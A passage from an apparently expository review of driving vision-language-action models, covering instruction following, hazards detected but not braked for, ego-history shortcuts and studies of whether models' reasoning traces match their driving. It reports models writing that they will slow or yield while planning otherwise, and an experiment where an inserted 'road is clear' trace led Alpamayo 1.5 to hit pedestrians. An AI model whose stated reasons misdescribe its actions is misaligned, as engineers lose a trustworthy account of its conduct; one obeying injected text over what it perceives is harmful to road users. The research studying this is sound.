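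LMDrive did best, with five safe runs and two correct refusals, but this may just be the result of overly cautious driving. On separate routes without passenger instructions, it scored 0.27 out of 1 for progress, compared with 0.77 for SimLingo. The six cases have no harmless counterparts, so they don't test whether LMDrive would also refuse harmless instructions.

Chen and colleagues built a model that estimates how well an instruction fits the scene, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. It uses *g* to scale the instruction's influence on the trajectory generator:

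*v* = *v*(scene) + *g* × [*v*(scene, instruction) − *v*(scene)]

Here *v* is the direction in which the generator moves from random noise towards a path. If *g* is 0, the car ignores the instruction when planning, and if *g* is 1, the instruction has its full effect. The method reduced the share of infeasible instructions that the model carried out from 53.4% to 14.2%, but in a separate test it also reduced the share of feasible instructions that the model followed from 61.6% to 43.8%. It only weakens an instruction and does not tell the passenger that the car has rejected it.

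### Making language matter

Ordinary driving data does little to teach a model to follow instructions. Each recorded scene comes with one path and an instruction that describes it, so a model that can predict the path from the images and ego history does not need the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots that handle objects. When given a new instruction in a familiar setting, they tend to carry out a task they learned well in training instead.

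One remedy is to train on several instructions for the same scene, each with its own path. SimLingo was trained this way in CARLA, which may be why it responds to instructions more than most models do. Chen and colleagues extended the approach to real recordings by having a VLM propose alternative paths and matching instructions. Adding these examples raised the paired success rate of their model's plans from 23.7% to 39.5%, and their full method reached 57.0%. These results are open-loop, so they show that the model chose better plans but not that it would execute them better.

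Ling and colleagues added a gate called BLUE to SimLingo. It turns the model's own text on or off based on the model's internal state just before the text would begin. They trained the gate on about 400 routes by comparing SimLingo's driving with and without text, and it turns the text on in about 21% of frames. Because BLUE controls the text the model generates, it doesn't test whether the car obeys a passenger.

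On Bench2Drive, using a gate to choose when to turn the text on raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2% and cut the average time per frame from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds. Most of the gain in success rate came from picking the right moments, since turning the text off in every frame gave 69.6% and turning it on at random in about a fifth of frames gave 70.0%. The right moments depend on the model as well as the road, as SimLingo reached only 71.6% with a gate trained for another driving VLA.

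## Hazards that are detected but not braked for

Alpamayo 1.5 can detect an ordinary-looking stopped car in its lane, slow down a little and still hit it. This failure is more dangerous than ignoring a passenger's instruction, which a driving model can do while still driving safely.

Cercola and colleagues call this failure a "perception-action binding gap". By their definition, detecting a hazard means only that researchers can recover it from the model's internal data, while acting on it means changing the plan enough to prevent a collision.

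### Three questions about a missed stop

When a plan runs into an obstacle, Cercola and colleagues ask three questions:

- Does the model's visual representation contain the hazard?
- Does the plan change when the hazard changes and everything else stays the same?
- Can the trajectory generator produce a safe stop at all?

The repair depends on why the model doesn't brake. If it misses the hazard, it needs better perception. If its trajectory generator can't produce a stop, it needs a better generator. If it detects the hazard and can produce a stop but still doesn't brake, it needs a stronger connection between perception and the trajectory generator.

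The team expresses the effect of the hazard on the plan as

Δ(*e*) = *D*[*q*(*z*(*o*₁, *e*)), *q*(*z*(*o*₀, *e*))]

Here *o*₁ is the camera input with the hazard, *o*₀ is the same input without it, and *e* is the ego history, which is the same for both. The network combines these inputs and its reasoning trace into an internal representation *z*. The trajectory generator uses *z* to produce a range of possible trajectories, *q*, and *D* measures how much the ranges for *o*₁ and *o*₀ differ. If Δ is zero, the model plans the same way whether or not a truck is standing in its lane.

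In practice, Cercola and colleagues use simpler measures than *D*, such as how far the car plans to travel and how often its plans run into the obstacle. They set no fixed threshold for the size of the effect, but call the hazard's influence insufficient if it changes the plan much less than another input does and the plan still hits the obstacle.

### Alpamayo 1.5 in front of an obstacle

For the main open-loop test, the team placed stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in CARLA. Every scene had a matching version without the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 planned six trajectories per scene, and 58.1% of the trajectories had a footprint intrusion, meaning the area the car would sweep overlapped the obstacle. At six new sites with different roads and scenery, the figure was 65.0%.

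The model's visual representation contained information about the obstacles. A linear classifier trained on it could tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998, meaning that, given one random scene of each kind, it would rank the one with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model's plans ran into it.

Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that a high AUC shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when planning. The plans did respond to some extent, since at 8 metres most trajectories slowed almost to a standstill, but they still ended inside the obstacle's footprint.

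An open-loop test scores a single plan, so it can't show whether the model would brake harder as it got closer. The team checked this with two closed-loop tests in AlpaSim. In one, they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in the lane. Front collisions rose from about a quarter of the 24 scenes to about four-fifths. Alpamayo had a front collision in 13 of the 18 scenes it had driven without one before the car was added. When the obstacle was 8 to 24 metres away, stopping required a deceleration of only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², so the ego vehicle must have been travelling at less than about 30 km/h.

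An inserted car might look unnatural, so the other test used a car that was already driving ahead in the recording. This lead car either drove on or stopped at a place it had actually reached in the recording. In 24 scenes, the ego vehicle could avoid the stopped car only by braking. The ego vehicle slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the matched run but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes. It never hit the lead car when that car drove on.

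### What the planned speed depends on

Cercola and colleagues changed one input at a time in 120 real recordings from the United States to find out which input controls the plan. Removing the ego history changed the planned motion along the road about ten times as much as blacking out the cameras did, and swapping the reasoning trace changed it least. In another 120 recordings, which NVIDIA had flagged for unusual events such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, removing the ego history had about 12 times as much effect as blacking out the cameras. The cameras' influence relative to the ego history was much greater for sideways motion than for motion along the road.

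Even a good driver would show part of this contrast. Planning the next six seconds requires knowing whether the car is moving at 5 or 15 m/s, so removing the ego history should change the plan a great deal. The small effect of blacking out the cameras is more worrying, because a driver who suddenly can't see should slow down.

The team also examined 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance correlated at 0.65 with the ego vehicle's current speed and at only 0.01 with the distance to the object. However, most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb that the ego vehicle didn't have to brake for, so a good driver's plans might show the same pattern. The matched scenes in CARLA are better evidence because the obstacle was in the way and the plan should have changed.

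### How ego history becomes a shortcut

In recorded driving, a car's current speed usually predicts its speed a few seconds later well. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 moments when a car is travelling at 10 m/s. In 990 of them, the driver holds that speed for the next 6.4 seconds and covers 64 metres. In the other ten, the driver brakes to a stop after 25 metres. A model that always predicts constant speed gets the final position exactly right in the 990 cases and is off by 39 metres in the other ten. Its average error is only 0.39 metres, but it would hit something in every scene that required a stop.

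Even the recorded stops do little to correct this. Braking from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes five seconds, which gives 50 training examples when sampled ten times per second. After about half a second, the ego history shows the speed falling, so the model can predict the rest of the stop by continuing the trend. Only the first few examples require it to connect the braking with something in the images.

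Recordings also rarely contain the situation in which the shortcut is most dangerous. Attentive drivers brake early, so they are seldom still moving at speed when they get close to a stationary obstacle. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes with their strict filter. The model therefore has almost no examples of late, hard braking to learn from, and tests on recorded drives will hardly ever reveal the problem.

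### Earlier evidence of the shortcut

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described this kind of error before driving VLAs existed. In its example, a model's camera image includes a dashboard brake light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the model learns to brake only when the light is on. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for the pedestrian ahead.

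In one experiment, two networks learned to drive in a realistic video-game city. They were identical except that one also received the car's past path. That network predicted held-out human driving better, but when it drove, it covered only about half the distance of the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

The shortcut can also keep a car from moving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) identifies an "inertia problem", in which a model learns to associate low speed with not accelerating and then has trouble restarting after a stop. More generally, a model that receives past observations may learn to repeat its previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem.

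Two later studies showed how much the shortcut could inflate scores on nuScenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network without camera input that received only the car's recent motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average trajectory error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a planner that uses cameras as well as the car's motion. VAD's plans collided in only two or three fewer of the 4,819 samples.

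The other study, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), explained why cameras had added so little. It found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. Blacking out every camera raised VAD's average error from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, while halving the speed given to VAD raised the error to 3.19 metres.

These studies established that planners relied on the car's own motion, but left open whether the planners had failed to detect the hazards in the images or had detected them without using that information. Cercola and colleagues set out to distinguish between these two possibilities.

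A model with more language ability may still rely on the speed it is given. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), VLMs given a false ego speed scored worse than random guessing on questions about the car's speed, apparently because they relied on that number without checking it against the images.

### Adding a stopping constraint

To find out whether Alpamayo 1.5 can produce a safe stop, Cercola and colleagues left its weights unchanged and intervened while it was generating a trajectory. The team modified each step from noise to trajectory:

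*x*(next) = *x* + Δ*t* × *v*(*x*) − *η*∇*E*(*x*)

In this formula, *x* is the unfinished trajectory, Δ*t* is the step size and *v* is the direction the network predicts. *E* is a penalty that grows as the trajectory goes further past a safe stopping point. *E* also penalizes hard acceleration, reversing and jerky motion. The gradient ∇*E* points in the direction that increases the penalty fastest, so subtracting it pushes the trajectory towards stopping in time. The strength of the push, *η*, rises from zero and then falls back.

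The safe stopping distance is

*d*(safe) = *d* − *ℓ* − *L* − *b*

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle's centre, *ℓ* is half the obstacle's length, *L* allows for the front part of the ego vehicle and *b* is a safety buffer. The result can't go below one metre. If *ℓ* is 2 metres, *L* is 4 metres and *b* is 1 metre, an obstacle 20 metres away leaves 13 metres for stopping, while one 8 metres away leaves only 1 metre.

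When the team supplied the exact position and size of each obstacle, footprint intrusion fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. At the original sites, all remaining intrusions involved obstacles 8 metres away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. Braking therefore may not have been able to prevent about a quarter of the intrusions recorded at those sites before the change.

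In 91% of the real scenes where all six ordinary plans hit the object, planning with the constraint avoided the object. The constraint therefore did more than select the best of the plans the model would have produced anyway.

In the closed-loop test, collisions fell from 13 to none, and the ego vehicle came to rest before reaching the stopped car in all 24 scenes. Its median clearance was 18 metres, far more than a human driver would leave. The constraint was always on and used positions from the simulator. The experiment shows that Alpamayo's trajectory generator can produce a stop, but a car on the road would have to work out for itself when and where to stop.

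### Reading the constraint from the model itself

The team next trained small readouts on Alpamayo's own visual representation to estimate whether an obstacle was in the lane and how far away it was, again without changing the driving model. The table shows the percentage of trajectories that hit the obstacle.

| Source of the constraint | Original sites | New sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 58.1 | 65.0 |
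| Exact position from the simulator | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| Summary of the wide camera's features | 13.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary of the wide and telephoto cameras' features | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Wide camera's features, with their layout preserved | 16.3 | 11.7 |

The summaries discard most of the information about where things are in the image. At the new sites, the summary of the wide camera's features made nearby obstacles seem further away than they were, so the constraint often failed to prevent contact. A readout that kept the image's layout reduced the average distance error from 3.28 to 2.21 metres.

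The 13.4% at the original sites looks better than the result with exact positions, but the readout that produced it also shortened plans on empty roads by 4.63 metres. The other readouts did not have this effect, which is encouraging, although the new sites had only 12 empty scenes to test this on.

The readouts trained in CARLA then failed on AlpaSim's more realistic images, where they could no longer separate scenes with a hazard from the matching scenes without one. Retraining them on AlpaSim images improved both detection and distance estimates, but the readouts were better at telling a car from an empty road than at telling a stopped car from one driving ahead. A system that braked on this signal would often brake for normal traffic.

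The AUC of 0.998 shows that Alpamayo registers the presence of an obstacle in CARLA, but not whether it can distinguish a stopped car from a moving one, which call for different responses. Motion is hard to judge from Alpamayo's four video frames because they span only 0.3 seconds. In that time, an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s gets 3 metres closer to a stopped car 40 metres ahead, which makes the car look only about 8% larger.

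*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) found more direct evidence of this confusion. When a stationary car was inserted into real recordings, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of its traces, and Alpamayo 2 Super in 24%. Some collisions with stopped cars may therefore come from misjudging the car's motion, which would make them partly a perception problem.

### Hazards in real images

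All the hazards in Cercola and colleagues' experiments were synthetic, so real ones might produce a stronger response. Theodoridis and colleagues came closer to real conditions by inserting computer-rendered pedestrians and cars into real recordings and leaving all other pixels unchanged. They placed each object on the path the human driver had taken, at a point the car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds.

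The table shows results for objects that the car would reach in two seconds. Each figure is the increase in the share of safe plans, in percentage points, when the model could see the object. The Alpamayo models were tested on scenes from NVIDIA's data and the others on NAVSIM, where a safe plan also had to stay on the road. DriveWAM and SimWAM are built on video-generation models instead of VLMs.

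| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The Alpamayo models clearly responded to the hazards, but usually not enough. Even in the best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62% of the plans were unsafe. The situations did not call for extreme braking. Even a car travelling at a steady 40 km/h, the highest speed in the data, needs to decelerate at only about 2.8 m/s² to stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds.

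The inserted objects were not perfectly realistic, but a standard object detector found 99.3% of them. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM on 308 scenes with real stationary vehicles, where an artificial appearance could not explain a failure. They changed only the speed that the models received. When the car would reach the vehicle in 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of each model's plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough.

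Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased pedestrians from real images and compared the plans that six models, including Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA and SimLingo, made with and without the pedestrians. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's actual path. When shown the pedestrian, the model avoided them in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Avoidance meant that the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

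That figure probably exaggerates the problem for some models. In most of the recordings the car was standing still, so the team told the models it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA receive several video frames, which would have contradicted the stated speed.

Other evidence shows that hazards do have some influence on the models' plans. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) added simulated glare or lens dirt to nuScenes images, either over the hazard or elsewhere. Covering the hazard changed the plans of AutoVLA, Impromptu VLA and Qwen-Drive, while the same damage elsewhere did not. With the hazard covered, AutoVLA and Impromptu VLA kept or increased their speed, while Qwen-Drive slowed down. AutoVLA's plans also collided more often, so seeing the hazard must normally prevent some collisions.

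These tests on real images are all open-loop, so they can't show whether a model would have braked in time at a later replanning step.

### Senna and VaVAM

Cercola and colleagues also looked for this failure in two models with different designs. Senna's VLM chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often described the vehicle. However, changing the speed it was given as input changed how often it braked.

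VaVAM plans from video and doesn't receive the car's speed as a separate input. In closed-loop tests it still collided in the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo 1.5, which suggests that the speed input alone doesn't cause the failure. It also left the road in most runs. Its plans ran into obstacles less often in recorded scenes, but VaVAM tends to react by moving sideways, and the intrusion measure counts a plan that misses the obstacle as a success even if it goes off the road.

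The comparison doesn't settle whether ego history causes the failures. A model can estimate its speed from video, and VaVAM also differs from Alpamayo in its training data, sensors and use of language. Similar failures occur in other models, but they may have different causes.

### Teaching a model to brake

If the shortcut comes from ordinary driving data, more training on such data could make it worse. Theodoridis and colleagues found signs of this in ReCogDrive, which is trained in three stages. Its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 after the first stage to 86.5 after the second and 90.8 after the third. But at speeds below 20 km/h, seeing a stationary car increased the share of safe plans by 10.4 points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and only 3.3 after the third. The model's action head also changed after the first stage, so the training data may not be the only reason for the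 drop from 10.4 to 4.9 points.

Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this failure to brake because it rewards a model's good attempts, and the model rarely attempts a proper stop. ReCogDrive generated 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, and the training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

They therefore created the missing examples. For each hazardous scene, they kept the human driver's path but replaced the speeds with steady braking to a stop one metre before the object, with deceleration capped at 8 m/s². They mixed these examples with equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes in which the inserted object was out of the way, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every inserted object. They then trained only the action head, for 276 steps.

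Averaged over all objects and distances, seeing the hazard raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 points after the new training, compared with 0.5 points before it, while the ordinary driving score barely changed (86.2 to 86.0). The model also improved with animals, which were not in the new training data. In the scenes with real stationary vehicles, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The vision-language part stayed frozen, so it must already have supplied enough information to tell that the path was blocked. This supports the idea that a model can represent a hazard without having learned to brake for it.

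Another approach changes the architecture so that the planner can't rely so easily on the car's own motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner that processes the scene separately from the ego status and depends less on the shortcut in nuScenes. It is uncertain how well such a fix would work in other models. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), related shortcuts in driving and robotics have each needed their own remedy or expensive corrections from an expert, and nobody has shown that a remedy for one works for another.

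## Stated reasons that do not match the driving

A model may write that it is slowing down for a hazard but not brake. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, edited a cyclist into a recorded street scene and compared what several models wrote with what they planned. One wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing.

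Researchers call a reasoning trace "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action, but in practice they use the word for three different properties. A trace may describe the scene accurately, agree with the planned action, or cause that action. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

Suppose the trace correctly says that a pedestrian is crossing and the car must stop, but the car drives on and would have done so whatever the trace said. That trace is accurate, but it neither agrees with the action nor influences it. Suppose instead that the trace says the car is slowing for a vehicle ahead, but there is no such vehicle, and the car slows only because its ego history shows that it was already slowing. That trace agrees with the action, but it is false and had no effect. A trace can also cause an action that it contradicts. When Nguyen and colleagues gave ORION a text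 telling it to accelerate, it braked more than it did with its own text. If that text had also described the road wrongly, it would have influenced the action without being accurate or agreeing with what the car did.

Each property needs its own test. Researchers check accuracy by comparing the trace with the scene, and agreement by comparing the trace with the trajectory. To check whether the trace influences the trajectory, they need matched pairs in which only the trace differs.

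### Traces that are wrong or not followed

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, measured accuracy and agreement in Alpamayo R1. They ran the model on 100 real clips, three times each with different random seeds, which gave 300 outputs. For 282 of these, they had labels of the vehicles and people nearby. Their measure of accuracy is

(things mentioned that are present) / (things that are mentioned, relevant or both)

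An output scores 1 for agreement if its trajectory matches the action described in its trace, and 0 if it doesn't. A "stop", for example, requires a speed below 0.5 m/s at the end of the plan. Accuracy averaged 35.3% and agreement 49.6%, for a mean "overall fidelity" of 42.5%. In a third of the outputs (94 of 282), the trace left out a nearby pedestrian. For traces that described a stop, the trajectory kept going 37.9% of the time. Traces about keeping the lane or moving slightly sideways always matched the trajectory.

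These figures probably make Alpamayo R1 look worse than it is. NVIDIA trained the model to write one sentence about whatever affects its decision. If a scene contains a lead vehicle, a car in the next lane and a pedestrian, a sentence that correctly names only the lead vehicle scores 1/3. An average of 35.3% is therefore about what a model could get by writing short, true sentences. Only 8.9% of outputs mentioned something that wasn't there.

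The pedestrian count has a similar problem. Mayumu and colleagues counted any pedestrian within 30 metres along the road and 15 metres to either side, which includes people on the pavement who are irrelevant to the plan. If the trace omits such a person, that is not evidence that the model failed to detect them. To show that it did fail, the researchers would have to look inside the network or test whether the plan changes when the pedestrian is removed.

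The 37.9% figure is more worrying, but the test for a stop is strict. A car that brakes gently from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² is still moving at 2.2 m/s when the 6.4-second plan ends, so it fails the test even though it is stopping. Mayumu and colleagues also identified the stated actions by keyword, which is unreliable. *Drive the Thoughts* tried a similar method on Alpamayo 1.5, with a dictionary of 200 phrases and fixed thresholds for speed and curvature. The method found 9 of the 26 mismatches that people had found, and 13 of its 22 alarms were false.

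Human labels are better evidence, and they still show a problem. For *Drive the Thoughts*, annotators who hadn't seen the trajectories judged 150 reasoning traces that Alpamayo 1.5 generated in AlpaSim. They rejected 50, mostly because the scene didn't support the trace. Only 16 of 42 traces about lane changes were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping the lane. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 didn't match the trajectory generated with them. The researchers chose the scenes for variety and one person labelled most of them, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

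### Good driving scores without reasoning

A reasoning trace that agrees with the driving may not have influenced it. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this by training the same VLM on different sets of inputs. Their data set, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from real drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample after receiving the true scene data and the path the human driver took. The table gives planning scores out of 100 over three seconds. In the closed-loop test, the other traffic followed its recorded motion and did not react to the car.

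| Training inputs and outputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, with reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Reasoning, but no ego history | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Reasoning, but no ego history or current motion | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning, but no ego history, current motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference, while removing the car's own motion and route cut the scores sharply. Song and colleagues then tested the model trained with all of these by replacing the decision in its trace with an incompatible one from another scene. Its scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2. Their "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis" is that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the plan.

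They also mirrored the sideways part of the ego history, so a car that had been merging from the left seemed to have merged from the right. The plan then turned the other way, but the trace still gave reasons for the original turn. This contradiction appeared in every sample they tested. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate plans did not fix it.

The model without images can score 92.5 only if the test seldom requires the car to react to anything. In such a test, a reasoning trace about a pedestrian can't improve the score, because seeing the pedestrian doesn't either. DriveMind shows that a model can learn to plan without its reasoning when the data allows it, but gives little evidence about whether reasoning would help in front of a blocked road.

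The score is also an indirect measure, because a trajectory can change without its score changing. Song and colleagues also examined the network's attention weights, which show how heavily it weights each part of the input when it writes the plan. In the last layer, 27% of the attention went to the text about motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. They take this as further evidence of a disconnect between the reasoning and the plan. But 19% is not negligible, and attention is a poor guide to how much an input influences the output.

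In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. They also scored plans for such altered situations against reference trajectories. The models that answered better did not plan better, and many plans either changed too much or did not change at all. With so few models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between answering and planning.

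### Replacing the text while the car drives

VLADriveBench measures agreement and causation on the same models, and the two results point in opposite directions.

Nguyen and colleagues sorted each trace and each commanded speed into accelerating, holding speed or slowing down. Ambiguous cases could fall into more than one class, and a trace and speed counted as agreeing if they shared any class. ORION's text and driving agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse in some cases, with only 13% agreement when a stopped car was 10 to 20 metres ahead in its lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such drops to Alpamayo 1.5's tendency to brake early, which means it is already driving slowly while the trace still calls for slowing down. Holding a low speed then counts as a disagreement, unless the car is moving at 1 m/s or less.

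The team then replaced the traces and kept everything else fixed. To check the method, they first reinserted each model's own text in the same way, and the trajectory did not change at all.

In a test of ORION, one reasoning trace that had preceded braking was inserted at every step of a drive along an empty road. It shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the trace's words into nonsense had almost the same effect, shortening the plan in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres. Text consisting only of the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's plan therefore depends on its text but not on what the text means. The high agreement between the two probably arises because both respond to the same images.

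Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On the same empty road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted traces that called for braking because of a pedestrian or another car, and one that called for accelerating. The table gives the change in distance, in metres, compared with the model's own text. The first column of figures is for a single plan, and the others are for a car that kept driving with the inserted text.

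| Inserted text | One plan, 2 s ahead | After 2 s of driving | After 4 s | After 5.9 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake for a pedestrian | −0.35 | −1.6 | −7.7 | −14.9 |
| Brake for a car | −0.39 | −2.1 | −10.2 | −20.1 |
| Accelerate | +0.08 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The growth from 0.39 to 20.1 metres is larger than one small change would produce by accumulating over time. A constant extra deceleration *b* puts a car ½*bt*² metres behind after *t* seconds. Losing 0.39 metres in two seconds corresponds to a *b* of about 0.2 m/s², which would put the car only 3.4 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. The distances the car actually lost correspond to a *b* between 1 and 1.3 m/s².

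Replanning is probably the reason. After the first plan the car is a little slower, so the next ego history shows a falling speed, and the inserted text calls for braking again. A model that relies heavily on its ego history will keep slowing down. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The single-plan figure is also an average over the whole route, including moments when the car was already slow and braking could reduce the distance it travelled only slightly.

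Another experiment tested whether text could keep Alpamayo 1.5 from stopping for a real obstacle. The model always stopped when it used its own reasoning traces. When it was given a trace at every step saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in 4 of 4 trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in 3 of 4. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane.

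Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override what the cameras show when the obstacle is visually marginal. One fewer crash in four trials doesn't establish a difference between the two pedestrian positions, but the contrast with the stopped car is large. However, a car differs from a pedestrian in more than size. The team also treats its effect sizes as upper bounds because Alpamayo was not trained on CARLA's images.

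### Two findings about the same model

Cercola and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. In their 120 real recordings, the trace affected the planned speed less than any other input did. In CARLA, they placed a stopped car 8 metres ahead. When they turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it, the share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres.

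| | Nguyen and colleagues | Cercola and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes | Empty roads in CARLA | Real recordings, and a stopped car in CARLA |
| Change to the trace | Text written to call for braking or accelerating | A swapped trace, or the model's own new trace after the car was turned |
| Measure | Change in distance after 2 s, and in closed loop | Shift of the whole planned path compared with other inputs, open-loop only |
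| Result | About −0.4 m per plan and −20.1 m after 5.9 s | Smallest shift of any input, and +0.41 m with the turned car |

Much of the difference comes from the set-ups. Many traces in ordinary driving contain similar instructions, such as to keep the lane or follow the car ahead, so swapping two of them often leaves the requested speed unchanged. A text that calls for braking on an empty road requests the largest possible change. The studies also used different comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues compared the effect with zero, while Cercola and colleagues compared it with the effect of the ego history, so a shift of 0.4 metres can be real and still be the smallest of the effects compared.

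The turned car is weaker evidence than it looks. At 8 metres most plans already slowed almost to a standstill, so there was little distance left to cut. A car across the lane is also shorter in the direction of travel. If the 8 metres was measured to the car's centre, turning it moved its near side more than a metre further away, which could explain why the plans got slightly longer. Cercola and colleagues call the result only corroborating, because turning the car changes the images as well as the trace. The result also fits the trial in which a false "road is clear" had no effect in front of a stopped car.

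A third group's results favour Cercola and colleagues. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces of four driving VLAs, including Alpamayo R1 and 1.5. A model may react to any new wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of meaning = (shift after the edit) − (shift after a paraphrase)

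Some edits reversed the stated decision, and others replaced it with one from another scene. These edits changed the trajectories much less than blacking out the cameras did, and blacking out the cameras had changed Alpamayo 1.5's speed far less than removing the ego history did. Unlike a random swap, these edits were designed to change the decision, so repetitive traces can't explain the small effect.

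It is still unclear how much the text matters on familiar images once the car is moving. The open-loop tests on real recordings found little influence, but a single plan in Nguyen and colleagues' tests also moved by less than half a metre, and the large effect appeared only when the car kept driving. None of these groups inserted braking texts in AlpaSim, where the images resemble Alpamayo's training data. If the car lost 20 metres there too, the open-loop tests would have underestimated the text's influence, but if it lost only two or three, CARLA's images would be the better explanation for the large effect.

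The two teams also got different driving results. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped for the stationary car in Nguyen and colleagues' trials, but it hit a stationary car in about four-fifths of Cercola and colleagues' AlpaSim scenes.

### A trade-off between explaining and passing on errors

A reasoning trace that controls the car can explain what the car does, but mistakes in the trace also become driving mistakes. Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on an empty road while generating text about speed bumps that weren't there, and it drove into pedestrians when its trace described the road as clear. If the trace doesn't control the car, its mistakes don't affect the driving, but an engineer who reads it after a crash learns nothing about the cause. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a trade-off, with Alpamayo 1.5 as an example of the first case and ORION as an example of the second.

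The meaning of ORION's text doesn't affect its plans, but nonsense text still shortened them by more than 0.4 metres. The text therefore can't explain ORION's driving and can still disturb it, so the mismatch isn't entirely harmless. The text also contradicted itself in 14.3% of the 126 outputs the team read, so it would be a poor guide even if the planner followed it.

A designer could try to avoid the trade-off by letting the text make the car more cautious but never less. That would have prevented the crashes with the pedestrians, but not the stops for imaginary speed bumps.

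### Training text and action to match

Several teams reward agreement between explanation and action during training. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), NVIDIA's method for Alpamayo-R1 penalises explanations that don't match the action, because a correct action with the wrong reason may be right only by accident. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes rules that penalise contradictions between the stated intention and the final decision. *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for roadworks, is rewarded when the declared manoeuvre matches the average curvature of the path. Curvature reflects steering, but the mismatches that Mayumu and colleagues found mostly involved braking.

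This kind of training may also strengthen the causal link. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo R1. They credit reinforcement learning, which only Alpamayo 1.5's released weights went through. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

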